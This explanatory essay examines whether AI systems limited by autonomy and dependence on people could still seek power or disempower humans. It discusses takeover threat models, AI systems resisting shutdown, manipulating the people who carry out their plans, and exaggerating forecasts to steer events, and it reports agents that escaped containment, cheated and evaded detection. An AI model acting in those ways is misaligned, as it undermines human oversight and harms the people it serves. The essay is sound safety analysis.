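# Can an AI that depends on human help disempower humans?

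## What are autonomy and efficacy, and why would an AI need them to take power?

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain so much power that humans lose the ability to shape what happens to them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree widely about how likely it is. One reason for doubt is that AI systems depend on people to start them, give them tools, and approve or carry out much of what they propose. How much this protects humans depends on a system's autonomy and efficacy. Autonomy is how far a system can act without external direction or control. Efficacy is how much it can affect its environment, given its abilities and how consequential that environment is.

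A model's autonomy and efficacy vary with how people deploy it. In a chat window, a language model, which produces text in reply to text, answers a question and stops. If the answer is a plan for moving money between accounts, the reader has to log in to the bank and move it. Suppose a company connects the same model to a web browser, an email account and a payment account, and adds software that feeds the result of each action back to the model so that it can choose the next one. The model can now move the money itself, without being retrained. This setup makes it an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps with limited direction from humans.

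Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that the profile of the same underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools. For that reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, recommend assessing the whole deployed system, which consists of the model and its controlling software, memory, tools, credentials and surroundings. In their example, a system with read-only access to a database cannot alter the records directly, but its outputs may influence a person or feed another program that has permission to alter them.

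### Autonomy and the human in the loop

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from A.0 to A.5, on a scale they adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. The scale describes a system in relation to its principal, which is usually the person or group that directs it but can occasionally be another AI system.

| Level | What the system does by itself | What the principal does |
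|---|---|---|
| A.0 No autonomy | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1 Restricted | A single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 Partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate | The majority of tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances do not hold |
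| A.5 Full | All tasks | Has no oversight or control |

People want AI to have more autonomy because it saves human labour. But according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, more autonomy requires external direction to become rarer or weaker. They regard autonomy level A.5 as undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned with human aims, and its capabilities are significantly limited.

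The same trade-off can also be described by the human's role. With a human in the loop, an action goes ahead only if a human approves it or carries it out. For example, the model drafts a payment and an employee submits it. With a human on the loop, the system makes the payment by itself while the employee watches and can step in. An employee who does nothing therefore blocks the payment when in the loop but lets it through when on the loop. With the human out of the loop, the system makes the payment and nobody can stop it.

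These terms do not correspond exactly to the levels. At A.5 the human is out of the loop. At A.3 the human is in the loop for critical decisions but may be on it or out of it for everything else, so how much control the human has depends largely on who decides which decisions are critical. The freedom people give a system also differs from how well the system uses it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system may have broad permissions and perform poorly on long tasks, while a more capable one works under close supervision. Removing that supervision would immediately raise the capable system's autonomy.

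### Efficacy, and what it costs to act through people

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that an AI system's efficacy depends on how much control it has within its environment and how much that environment matters to human life and well-being. In their examples, a financial adviser that executes trades worth millions of dollars has more efficacy than one that recommends trades, and a medical system that administers treatment through connected devices has more than one that suggests a diagnosis to a physician.

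They divide control, or causal impact, into four grades: observation only; constrained impact, which is typically local and temporary; intermediate impact, which is substantial and lasting; and comprehensive impact, which approaches full control of the environment. They also distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment, such as a game, has strict boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through what humans decide or do with its outputs. In a physical environment, it acts on tangible objects without a human in between. Combining the grades of control with the kinds of environment gives a matrix of scores from E.0 to E.5.

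| Environment | System only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A system that depends on human help acts in a mediated environment. If its impact there is comprehensive, it scores E.4 for efficacy. The same impact in a physical environment scores E.5, so having to act through people lowers efficacy by one level. A Waymo car, which steers itself through real traffic, also scores E.4.

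It would be a mistake to rely heavily on that single step, because its size comes from how the matrix is built and not from any measurement. Except for systems that only observe, every score is the sum of 1, 2 or 3 for the impact and 0, 1 or 2 for the environment, so mediation lowers the score by one step at every grade of impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scores heuristics for use before the event, say that the weights of the environments may need adjusting for particular uses, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might also be included. They mention one possible measure, empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. It is a number between 0 and 1 for how far an agent can influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. Values below 0.33 would count as constrained impact and values from 0.67 upwards as comprehensive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not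 calculate it for any of the systems they score.

The E.4 entry is also peculiar because of what reaching it would require. In a mediated environment, humans interpret, decide or act at every point where the system's outputs could affect the world, so a system can come close to full control only if people nearly always do what its outputs recommend. The matrix scores measure how serious that situation would be, but not whether any system could bring it about.

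Purely digital action has no clear place in the matrix. A program that executes trades by itself touches no tangible object, and no human mediates the trades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face this problem when they score Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a model that could operate a browser and call other software. They describe it as working mainly in a mediated environment with some capacity to shape the world more directly, and give it A.3 and E.3. They give ChatGPT-3.5 in a plain chat window A.2 and E.2. The difference is in the direction the payment example suggests, but some of it comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet being a newer and better model, and both models date from 2024 or earlier.

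A system can also have high autonomy but low efficacy. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy score as Claude with its tools, A.3. Its efficacy is only E.1 because its moves change nothing outside the game, and a system confined in that way doesn't threaten anyone's power, even if it is highly autonomous.

### Why a system might seek power

Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom of action, usually as a means to another goal. The most widely discussed argument that AI systems might do this on a disastrous scale comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It concerns systems with three properties:

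- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- Agentic planning: they make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining and keeping power over humans and the environment would bring about.

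The argument itself has six premises, and each assumes the ones before it.

1. By 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build systems with all three properties.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they meet in use, than to build systems that would do so and still look attractive enough to deploy.
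4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. Carlsmith's yardstick is more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

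Carlsmith assigned rough probabilities to the premises and estimated from them about a 5% chance that all this happens by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. He describes the estimate as subjective and highly unstable.

Agentic planning requires autonomy, because Carlsmith's systems carry out plans as well as make them. A system that only answers questions, which the literature calls an oracle, meets half of that condition and needs somebody else to carry out its plans. Efficacy has two components, a system's abilities and a consequential environment. Advanced capability concerns the abilities, and deployment provides the environment, without which the power-seeking could not scale to nearly all of humanity. Strategic awareness does not require efficacy, since a system could have a perfectly accurate model of how to gain power and no means of gaining any. Carlsmith counts persuasion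 among the tasks that bring power, so his definition already includes a system that acts through people.

Intelligence does not automatically supply efficacy either. Writers on this subject often compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. He adds that a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Humans gained power over other species through culture, technology and organisation as well as intelligence, and an AI system would need some equivalent.

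The reason to expect an AI to seek power is instrumental convergence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as the claim that certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. They imagine a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it pay for computing or hire research assistants. Hiring assistants is a way of acting through people. A companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any final goal, so high intelligence does not guarantee that a system will be kind.

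Carlsmith contrasts this danger with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it. A system whose developers had got its goals right would have no reason to work against them, so the worry depends on misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its developers or users intend.

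Bales and colleagues also ask how a system that sought power might get it. It might be far more capable than any human at the relevant tasks. There might be a great many copies of it, since software is easy to copy, and the copies might cooperate. Or humans might hand power over because the systems do useful work, as when a military gives them control of drones. Bales and colleagues report doubts about the argument's foundations too. Goertzel has argued that the important question is whether power serves the goals future systems will actually have, which human intentions and training will constrain. Drexler holds that people can build advanced systems without goals of the relevant kind. Neither doubt refutes the argument, but both show that it depends heavily on facts about systems that do not exist yet.

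### What it means for humans to lose power

Even if AI systems gain power, it takes a further argument to show that humans lose it. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to, since money and technology help an agent get things done. An agent can gain power-to without taking anything from anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients who recover can also do more than before. The inference from AI systems gaining power to humans losing it seems to work only because the word "power" changes meaning between the two claims.

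Bales then distinguishes three ways in which humans could be worse off. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Some power over people is legitimate, and he borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who directs the players with their consent and for their good. Incapacitation means losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, for example because food, shelter or social connections are out of reach. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Someone might live comfortably under complete disenfranchisement. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide what becomes of it.

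How far any of this would go depends heavily on what Bales calls the scope of a system's goals. A stock-trading system with a narrow goal might aim to give advice on one trade within the next minute, and controlling civilisation would not help it do that. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means, has a use for nearly everything, including resources that people need. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals.

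Bales's analysis implies that an AI system's need for human help, usually seen as a restraint on it, can also be a motive for taking power. He argues that a system might want power over humans to direct their labour and to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Both reasons apply only to a system that still has something to gain or fear from humans. A very weak system could not get power over people, and a very strong one might have no use for it. Bales calls the range between them the Goldilocks zone. He also allows that a system could be strong in the abilities needed to seize power but weak in others, and so still benefit from human work.

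An AI system with this motive need not use force. Nations often benefit from one another's labour through trade, which is cheaper and less risky than war, and an AI system might likewise pay for work. Such employment need not damage people's lives and could improve them, although Bales notes that economic leverage can also become a form of control. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if we assume very capable systems with very broad goals, but that the arguments for this assumption are speculative.

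### Does usefulness lead to pursuit?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference from power being useful to agents pursuing it. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, including power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's conclusion requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, while the usual reasoning establishes something much closer to Goal Realization.

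Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals does not sacrifice all the others to get something useful for one of them. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, for example by caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value some other goal so highly that a feasible amount of it outweighed that harm. He finds no good evidence that developers will produce and deploy such systems.

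As part of his evidence, he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This does show that present models don't read instructions as literally as the AIs in older thought experiments, but it is weak evidence of how they would act. The model was answering one hypothetical question in a chat window. It had no tools or payment account to use and nothing to gain.

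Thorstad also examines mathematical results that people cite as proof of instrumental convergence, chiefly a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the total reward the agent would collect by acting optimally from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) makes power count only future rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, for most ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states.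 Shutdown has the fewest options possible because it leads only back to itself, so avoiding it is better under most reshufflings.

Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through forever but never leave. Dreamland has more options than the alternatives, so by the theorem most reshufflings favour going there. If real agents behaved that way, designers would have an easy remedy for the danger. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognise that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then the number of options is a poor guide to what agents do. His deepest objection is that the number of reshufflings that favour a behaviour is weak evidence of how likely training is to produce it. For example, someone who values helping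 an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was not at serious risk of having the two values swapped.

The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney concedes a good deal. He models agents that maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. He draws their goals at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance and rules none out. One position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Tarsney defines "larger" in four ways. Under three of them, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one, and under the fourth it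 is at least as likely to.

However, many positions cannot be ranked by power at all. For example, suppose an agent has two options that affect which of four outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 does better with the first option, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 does better with the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. We therefore need to know something about the agent's goals to say which option is more powerful in a sense that predicts behaviour.

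This limitation matters less as power approaches absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be at least as well off as it could be in any other position, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers, unless they already had very good prospects without it or stood to lose a great deal by seeking it. In such cases, the usefulness of power does make agents likely to pursue it, at least if they maximise expected utility and have no built-in aversion to seeking power. Tarsney cautions that real AI systems may not have anything like random goals, and that power in his sense does not always come at others' expense. For example, in a group of friends who would each defer to anyone's choice of pizza toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza.

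Thorstad's strongest claim is about what a wide range of agents would be likely to do, so it does not fully answer Carlsmith. Carlsmith says that some deployed systems will seek power and that their combined effects will disempower humans, which does not require any single system to aim at control of the world. Thorstad's bank example also depends on his having values that compete with money, and he and Carlsmith disagree about whether developers can reliably give AI systems such values. Thorstad does show that the usefulness of power is not enough to support the argument by itself. The present evidence neither establishes nor rules out a motive for catastrophic power-seeking.

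Tarsney's result also implies that an agent's motive to seek near-absolute power depends on its means, because such power is more tempting when the agent has a good chance of getting it. A system that needs people to carry out its plans has a poor chance and risks discovery whenever it asks for help, so limits on its autonomy and efficacy reduce what it could expect to gain by trying. That restraint lasts only as long as the limits do, and an agent that behaved well because seizing power was hopeless might decide differently once someone gave it accounts, tools and time.

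### The argument from limits

If a system is unable to take power, it hardly matters whether it would want to. This is the attraction of arguing from what AI systems cannot do. The thought is common enough that Sienicki and Sienicki list "AI has no body" and "humans will remain in control" among the standard objections to fears of catastrophe. In its full form the argument has four steps:

1. Taking power from humans requires many steps that humans would oppose.
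2. A system with limited autonomy and efficacy needs human cooperation for some of those steps.
3. Humans will withhold that cooperation.
4. So the system cannot take power.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its premises must accept its conclusion. Another advantage is that it needs no theory of what AI systems want. But it is sound only if the premises are true of a particular system, in a particular deployment, for as long as people use it.

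The claim that the system needs human cooperation can turn out to be false in two ways. Developers may misjudge the system's limits, because it can do more than their tests revealed or because a channel they thought was closed is open. Or they may judge the limits correctly and then remove them, as the company in the opening example did when it connected its model to a payment account for an ordinary commercial reason.

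People may not withhold cooperation from an AI if it persuades them or they stop paying attention. An employee who approves hundreds of payments a day is formally in the loop for each one, but one careless approval is enough to send the money. People also can't refuse to cooperate if they don't realise they are cooperating, and a single step towards power may look like routine work to the person who carries it out.

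Humans may not oppose an AI gaining power. Bales and colleagues point out that people may hand it over voluntarily because AI systems are useful. Delegation is not yet disempowerment, since people may still be able to take the power back, but it means that a loss of control need not begin with anything humans would try to stop.

Finally, the conclusion applies only to the AI system, not to the people who use it. A group of people who want to rule over others can start an AI system, correct its mistakes and carry out its plans, providing all the cooperation that the argument assumes humans will refuse. This route to disempowerment requires very little autonomy from the AI, because its users can act on their own. Bales mentions it but sets it aside to concentrate on takeover by AI systems themselves.

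## Can an AI that acts only when asked seek power?

A language model does nothing until it receives text. Many people find this reassuring, because a system that can't start anything by itself seems unable to start taking power. What this rules out depends on which of three things people mean when they say that an AI "cannot initiate activity".

| What people may mean | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
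|---|---|---|
| The system runs only when called | Activity before a request arrives | Long unsupervised work after a request arrives |
| It has no goals that last between calls | Plans that stretch across separate requests | Pursuit of a goal within one request |
| It takes no steps beyond the answer | Direct action on the world | Influence on whoever reads the answer |

Running only when called is a weak limit that applies even to the models inside AI agents. In the earlier payment example, the model stops after every call, but the agent carries on because the controlling software keeps calling the model. If a manager asks such an agent to cut the company's computing costs, that one request can start a task of thousands of steps, and the manager may see none of them until the agent reports back. A timer, rather than a person, could also call the model every minute.

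In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. People had assigned the tasks, so requiring the agents to wait for a request would not have prevented the cheating.

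Goals can last between calls even in a system with no memory. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, and these usually stay the same from one call to the next. If they make the system favour some outcome, every answer may promote that outcome, even though the system remembers none of its earlier answers. A system with no lasting goal might still pursue a temporary one forcefully for the length of a request.

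Most proposals for passive AI are for systems that only answer questions, but their proponents disagree about whether such systems would also lack goals.

### The case for systems that only answer

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for "tool AI" in 2012. Armstrong quotes his definitions in *Tools versus agents* (2012). Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. The agent then executes that action, while the tool explains the calculation to its user, including what the action is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also give high values of the parameter.

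Armstrong illustrates the attraction of a tool with a system asked to prevent human suffering. It finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would show its users both, and they would choose the second. They would also learn that they had specified the goal badly and could correct it before anyone was hurt.

An oracle is similar, but it may have the goal of answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined how people might confine an oracle, restrict it to answering and check its accuracy. They also considered how it might exploit its users' psychological weaknesses. They cautiously concluded that oracles would probably be safer than unrestricted systems of similar ability.

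Eric Drexler proposed something broader in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Developing new services could itself be a service. Together, the services might do everything people want from a general-purpose agent, including improving AI, without any single system having goals for the world at large. A service can act without asking first. A self-driving car, for example, steers without asking its passenger, but its task is limited to one journey. Drexler therefore relies mainly on narrow tasks for safety, and less on having a person carry out each recommendation.

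Another argument for oracles is that they may be easier to regulate. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (Byrnes, 2019) responds to the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that people would build agents anyway because agents get more done. Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that somebody has solved the technical problem of making a safe oracle. He replies that there will always be a more powerful and less safe system to build, so society must agree to stop somewhere. It could stop at oracles, with a rule that advanced general systems may do nothing except put pixels on a screen. Outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying this, whereas a rule that agents must have a "low impact" would lead to endless disputes about what counts as low.

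Byrnes also suggested that oracles could advise people on building better oracles or safe agents. He had low confidence in all this, and in 2022 he added a note that the post had errors and certainly did not reflect his current thinking. The argument about verification still has some force, but it shows only that the rule would be useful if people kept to it, not that a system obeying the rule would be harmless.

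### How Scientist AI is meant to predict without pursuing goals

The most ambitious recent proposal is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would generate theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. They want it to help scientists, check actions that AI agents propose, and assist research on more advanced AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet, in which developers direct growing capability toward explanation and prediction instead of open-ended agency.

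In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how the central component, the Predictor, should work. They trace unwanted goals to two features of current training. Models learn to imitate human text, and with it human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that human raters approve of, which teaches them to influence people. Their design is meant to remove both sources.

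It deals with imitation by changing the data. Software would label every record as either a fact or a claim. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs, and proven statements would count as facts. Nearly everything else would be recorded as something somebody said. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society asserted in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The Predictor must then estimate whether the assertion is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why the Society made it. In the same way, the Predictor could learn from a dictator's speeches that dictators seek power, without learning to continue the speeches as the dictator would.

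The second change concerns the training target. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follows from combining a starting view, or prior, with evidence. In symbols, the target is

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

where P₀ is the prior, D_n is a fixed data set of n records, and the expression gives the probability of y if x is true. The prior favours simpler theories of the world. The training loss, a number that measures the Predictor's errors, is zero only if the Predictor matches P_n on every question. What happens after somebody publishes an answer does not enter into it. Developers may not even choose between versions of the Predictor by comparing how well their forecasts did in use. They may add new observations to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

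Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. The Predictor can still forecast the consequences of actions, including its own answers. A doctor can likewise predict how a patient will react to a diagnosis without choosing the diagnosis for its effect.

Separate code, which people can audit, handles any action. Before releasing an answer, this code uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) by a set amount or more, the code withholds it. The same check can apply to an agent's actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the code compares the Predictor's forecasts with safety thresholds before allowing the installation. *AI Safety*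 recommends combining this check with other controls that are at least partly independent of the Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit despite the check:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with roughly the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. The strength of the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

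Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, and that 1% of Predictors make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure is so small because the example does. If a single misunderstanding, such as treating flattery as harmless, caused all the errors, the share would be 1 in 100. The theorem doesn't establish how often training would produce such misunderstandings, and nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice.

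So far, Scientist AI is a design with a safety argument, not a working system. The paper gives requirements for the software that labels the data, but no finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical validation to future work. LawZero (2026), the non-profit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate its core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring magazine article, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

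Bengio has become more hopeful. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he is now very convinced that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. He also acknowledged that most leading laboratories still favour agents, partly for commercial reasons. Even if the approach succeeds completely, its safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the behaviour of agents built on top of the Predictor.

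### When the answer is a plan

Armstrong thinks tool AI would be only slightly safer than an agent. A superintelligent tool's most effective plan would be a long series of specific steps, such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. The plan would not be labelled "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases", and nobody could tell from the steps where they led, so users would depend on the tool's summary.

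The rule for choosing summaries then matters as much as an agent's goal does. If the designers ask for summaries that people will later agree were good, a plan that alters people's minds until they agree would satisfy the rule. Asking people to pick the best of several summaries wouldn't solve the problem, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. The designers could make spot checks, which Armstrong considers better than nothing but weak security.

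A summary can steer its reader without containing a false statement. If a minister asks for three options out of several hundred, whoever selects the three has already made much of the decision. An AI system that selects the options has the same influence, and it might select them for thousands of ministers and managers at once.

Armstrong also considers how people would react as they carried out a plan. If a plan began with murdering a series of named people, those carrying it out would notice after a victim or two and stop. The plan would achieve little, so a system that ranked plans by their actual results would rank it low. The same system would rank highly any plan that people would not want to stop until it was too late. The system would also tend to favour plans in which people kept coming back to it for advice, because a superintelligent adviser is a useful resource.

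Whether this argument works depends on what the system ranks. Commenters on Armstrong's post pointed out that Karnofsky's tool only has to report which plans would score best, and has no stake in whether anyone adopts them. We can imagine three versions:

- It scores each plan as if people would carry it out in full. The murderous plan may then come top, but an honest report would make it visible.
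- It predicts how people would react while carrying out the plan. This is more useful, since a plan for a bridge is no good if the council will cancel it halfway. But it also favours plans that win people over.
- It scores its own reports by what would happen if people read them. A misleading report would then score well whenever it led to better results by the system's measure.

Armstrong's pessimism fits the last version best. Under the other two, the system has no reason to misdescribe a plan, although its users may still fail to understand a truthful description of a very complicated one. Designers who want a tool therefore can't rely on the label and need to know that training has not produced a system that chooses reports for their effects.

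### From oracle to agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that any oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would have goals. According to LessWrong's summary of his argument, a system that finds the few correct beliefs among many incorrect ones must already be optimising for correctness. More computing power would help it do this, so it might decide to turn everything outside its confinement into computers, killing everyone.

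This argument moves too quickly from selecting beliefs to selecting actions. A chess program can examine millions of moves without looking for ways to obtain a faster processor, because its search covers only moves. A participant in the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explained how a dangerous agent differs from an oracle. The agent's outputs are selected to bring about some outcome, so they would change if people planned to respond differently. The oracle's outputs depend on something like truth, so they would stay the same whatever people planned to do with them.

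A critic in the same discussion thought that the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. He said he could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality. If someone always plays the highest-rated move, the classifier and the player together pursue victory, even though the classifier only labels moves. Another participant gave the example of someone who asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installs whatever it produces, so that a human carries out the last step but contributes no judgement.

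Bengio, Cohen and colleagues accept that people could deliberately turn Scientist AI into an agent. They would ask it how to achieve a goal, take the recommended action, report the result and ask again, and a short program could run this loop. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose to prevent this conversion with technical guardrails, security measures and laws, so the protection would come partly from outside the system. Byrnes had hoped that turning an oracle into an agent would at least be harder than removing an agent's permission checks, but he doubted that the barrier would be high and wasn't sure there would be one at all.

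An agent might also emerge by accident. A defender of the approach argued that this is more likely when training puts more weight on outcomes in the world and measures them over longer periods. A system that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's stock price is at one extreme. Present language models, which developers also train on the results of shorter tasks, are well short of that. A system whose training depends only on its outputs, and not on their effects, is at the other extreme, where agency seems least likely but still possible.

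But another participant noted that agency is useful, so a passive system may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and more computing power may itself make agency more likely. Someone who needs a system good enough to cure cancer would have to weigh the benefit of passivity against the effect of the extra computing power. Nobody in the discussion knew how to calculate the net result.

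Despite these objections, an oracle can still be safer than an agent, because a person who receives an answer can ignore it, ask a colleague or stop halfway. A program that executes the answer automatically does none of this unless somebody has written it to. But an oracle's safety depends on both how its developers trained it and how people use it, and either can change while the screen looks the same.

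### Self-fulfilling predictions

Even a system that only publishes honest probabilities can change what happens, because people react to its forecasts. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run this month. If it publishes 5%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it publishes 98%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 98%. Both forecasts are calibrated, meaning that over many such cases, runs would happen as often as the system said.

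A common way to score forecasts is the Brier loss, (q − y)², where q is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has probability p and the forecast is also p, the expected loss is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This comes to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the alarming one. A system that chose between them by expected score would therefore publish 98% and cause the run. It would do so even if it had no aim of harming the bank or getting money, because a near-certain run is easier to predict than an unlikely one.

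Such a system might not even be honest. Let f(q) be the chance of a run after the system publishes q. The expected loss is then

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q))

The first term penalises miscalibration, while the second is small when the event is nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. Suppose that publishing a forecast of 100% would raise the chance of a run to 98.5%. The expected loss would be 0.015, lower than for the calibrated forecast of 98%, so the system would do better by exaggerating.

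If the forecast has no effect on the event, the Brier loss rewards a forecaster for reporting the true probability, and this problem does not arise. It arises when a system chooses a forecast by considering what will happen after it is public, or when developers do something equivalent by continuing to use whichever model has the best record. In the example, a model that always published the alarming forecast would have the better record. A system of this kind would also have a reason to seek influence more generally, since controlling events is one way to predict them.

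*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies such situations and distinguishes stable predictions from optimal ones. A prediction is stable if it is the best one for the data that results from publishing it. It is optimal if no other prediction would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data it produces. Both bank forecasts are stable, but neither is optimal if an exaggerated one scores better. One remedy is to retrain repeatedly on new data and aim only for stability. If people react weakly enough to forecasts, this settles on a single stable prediction. In the bank example they react too strongly, because moving from the lower forecast to the higher one raises the chance of a run by the same amount. Retraining could then end at either forecast, depending on where it began, so it could settle on the one that makes a run more likely without aiming for a run.

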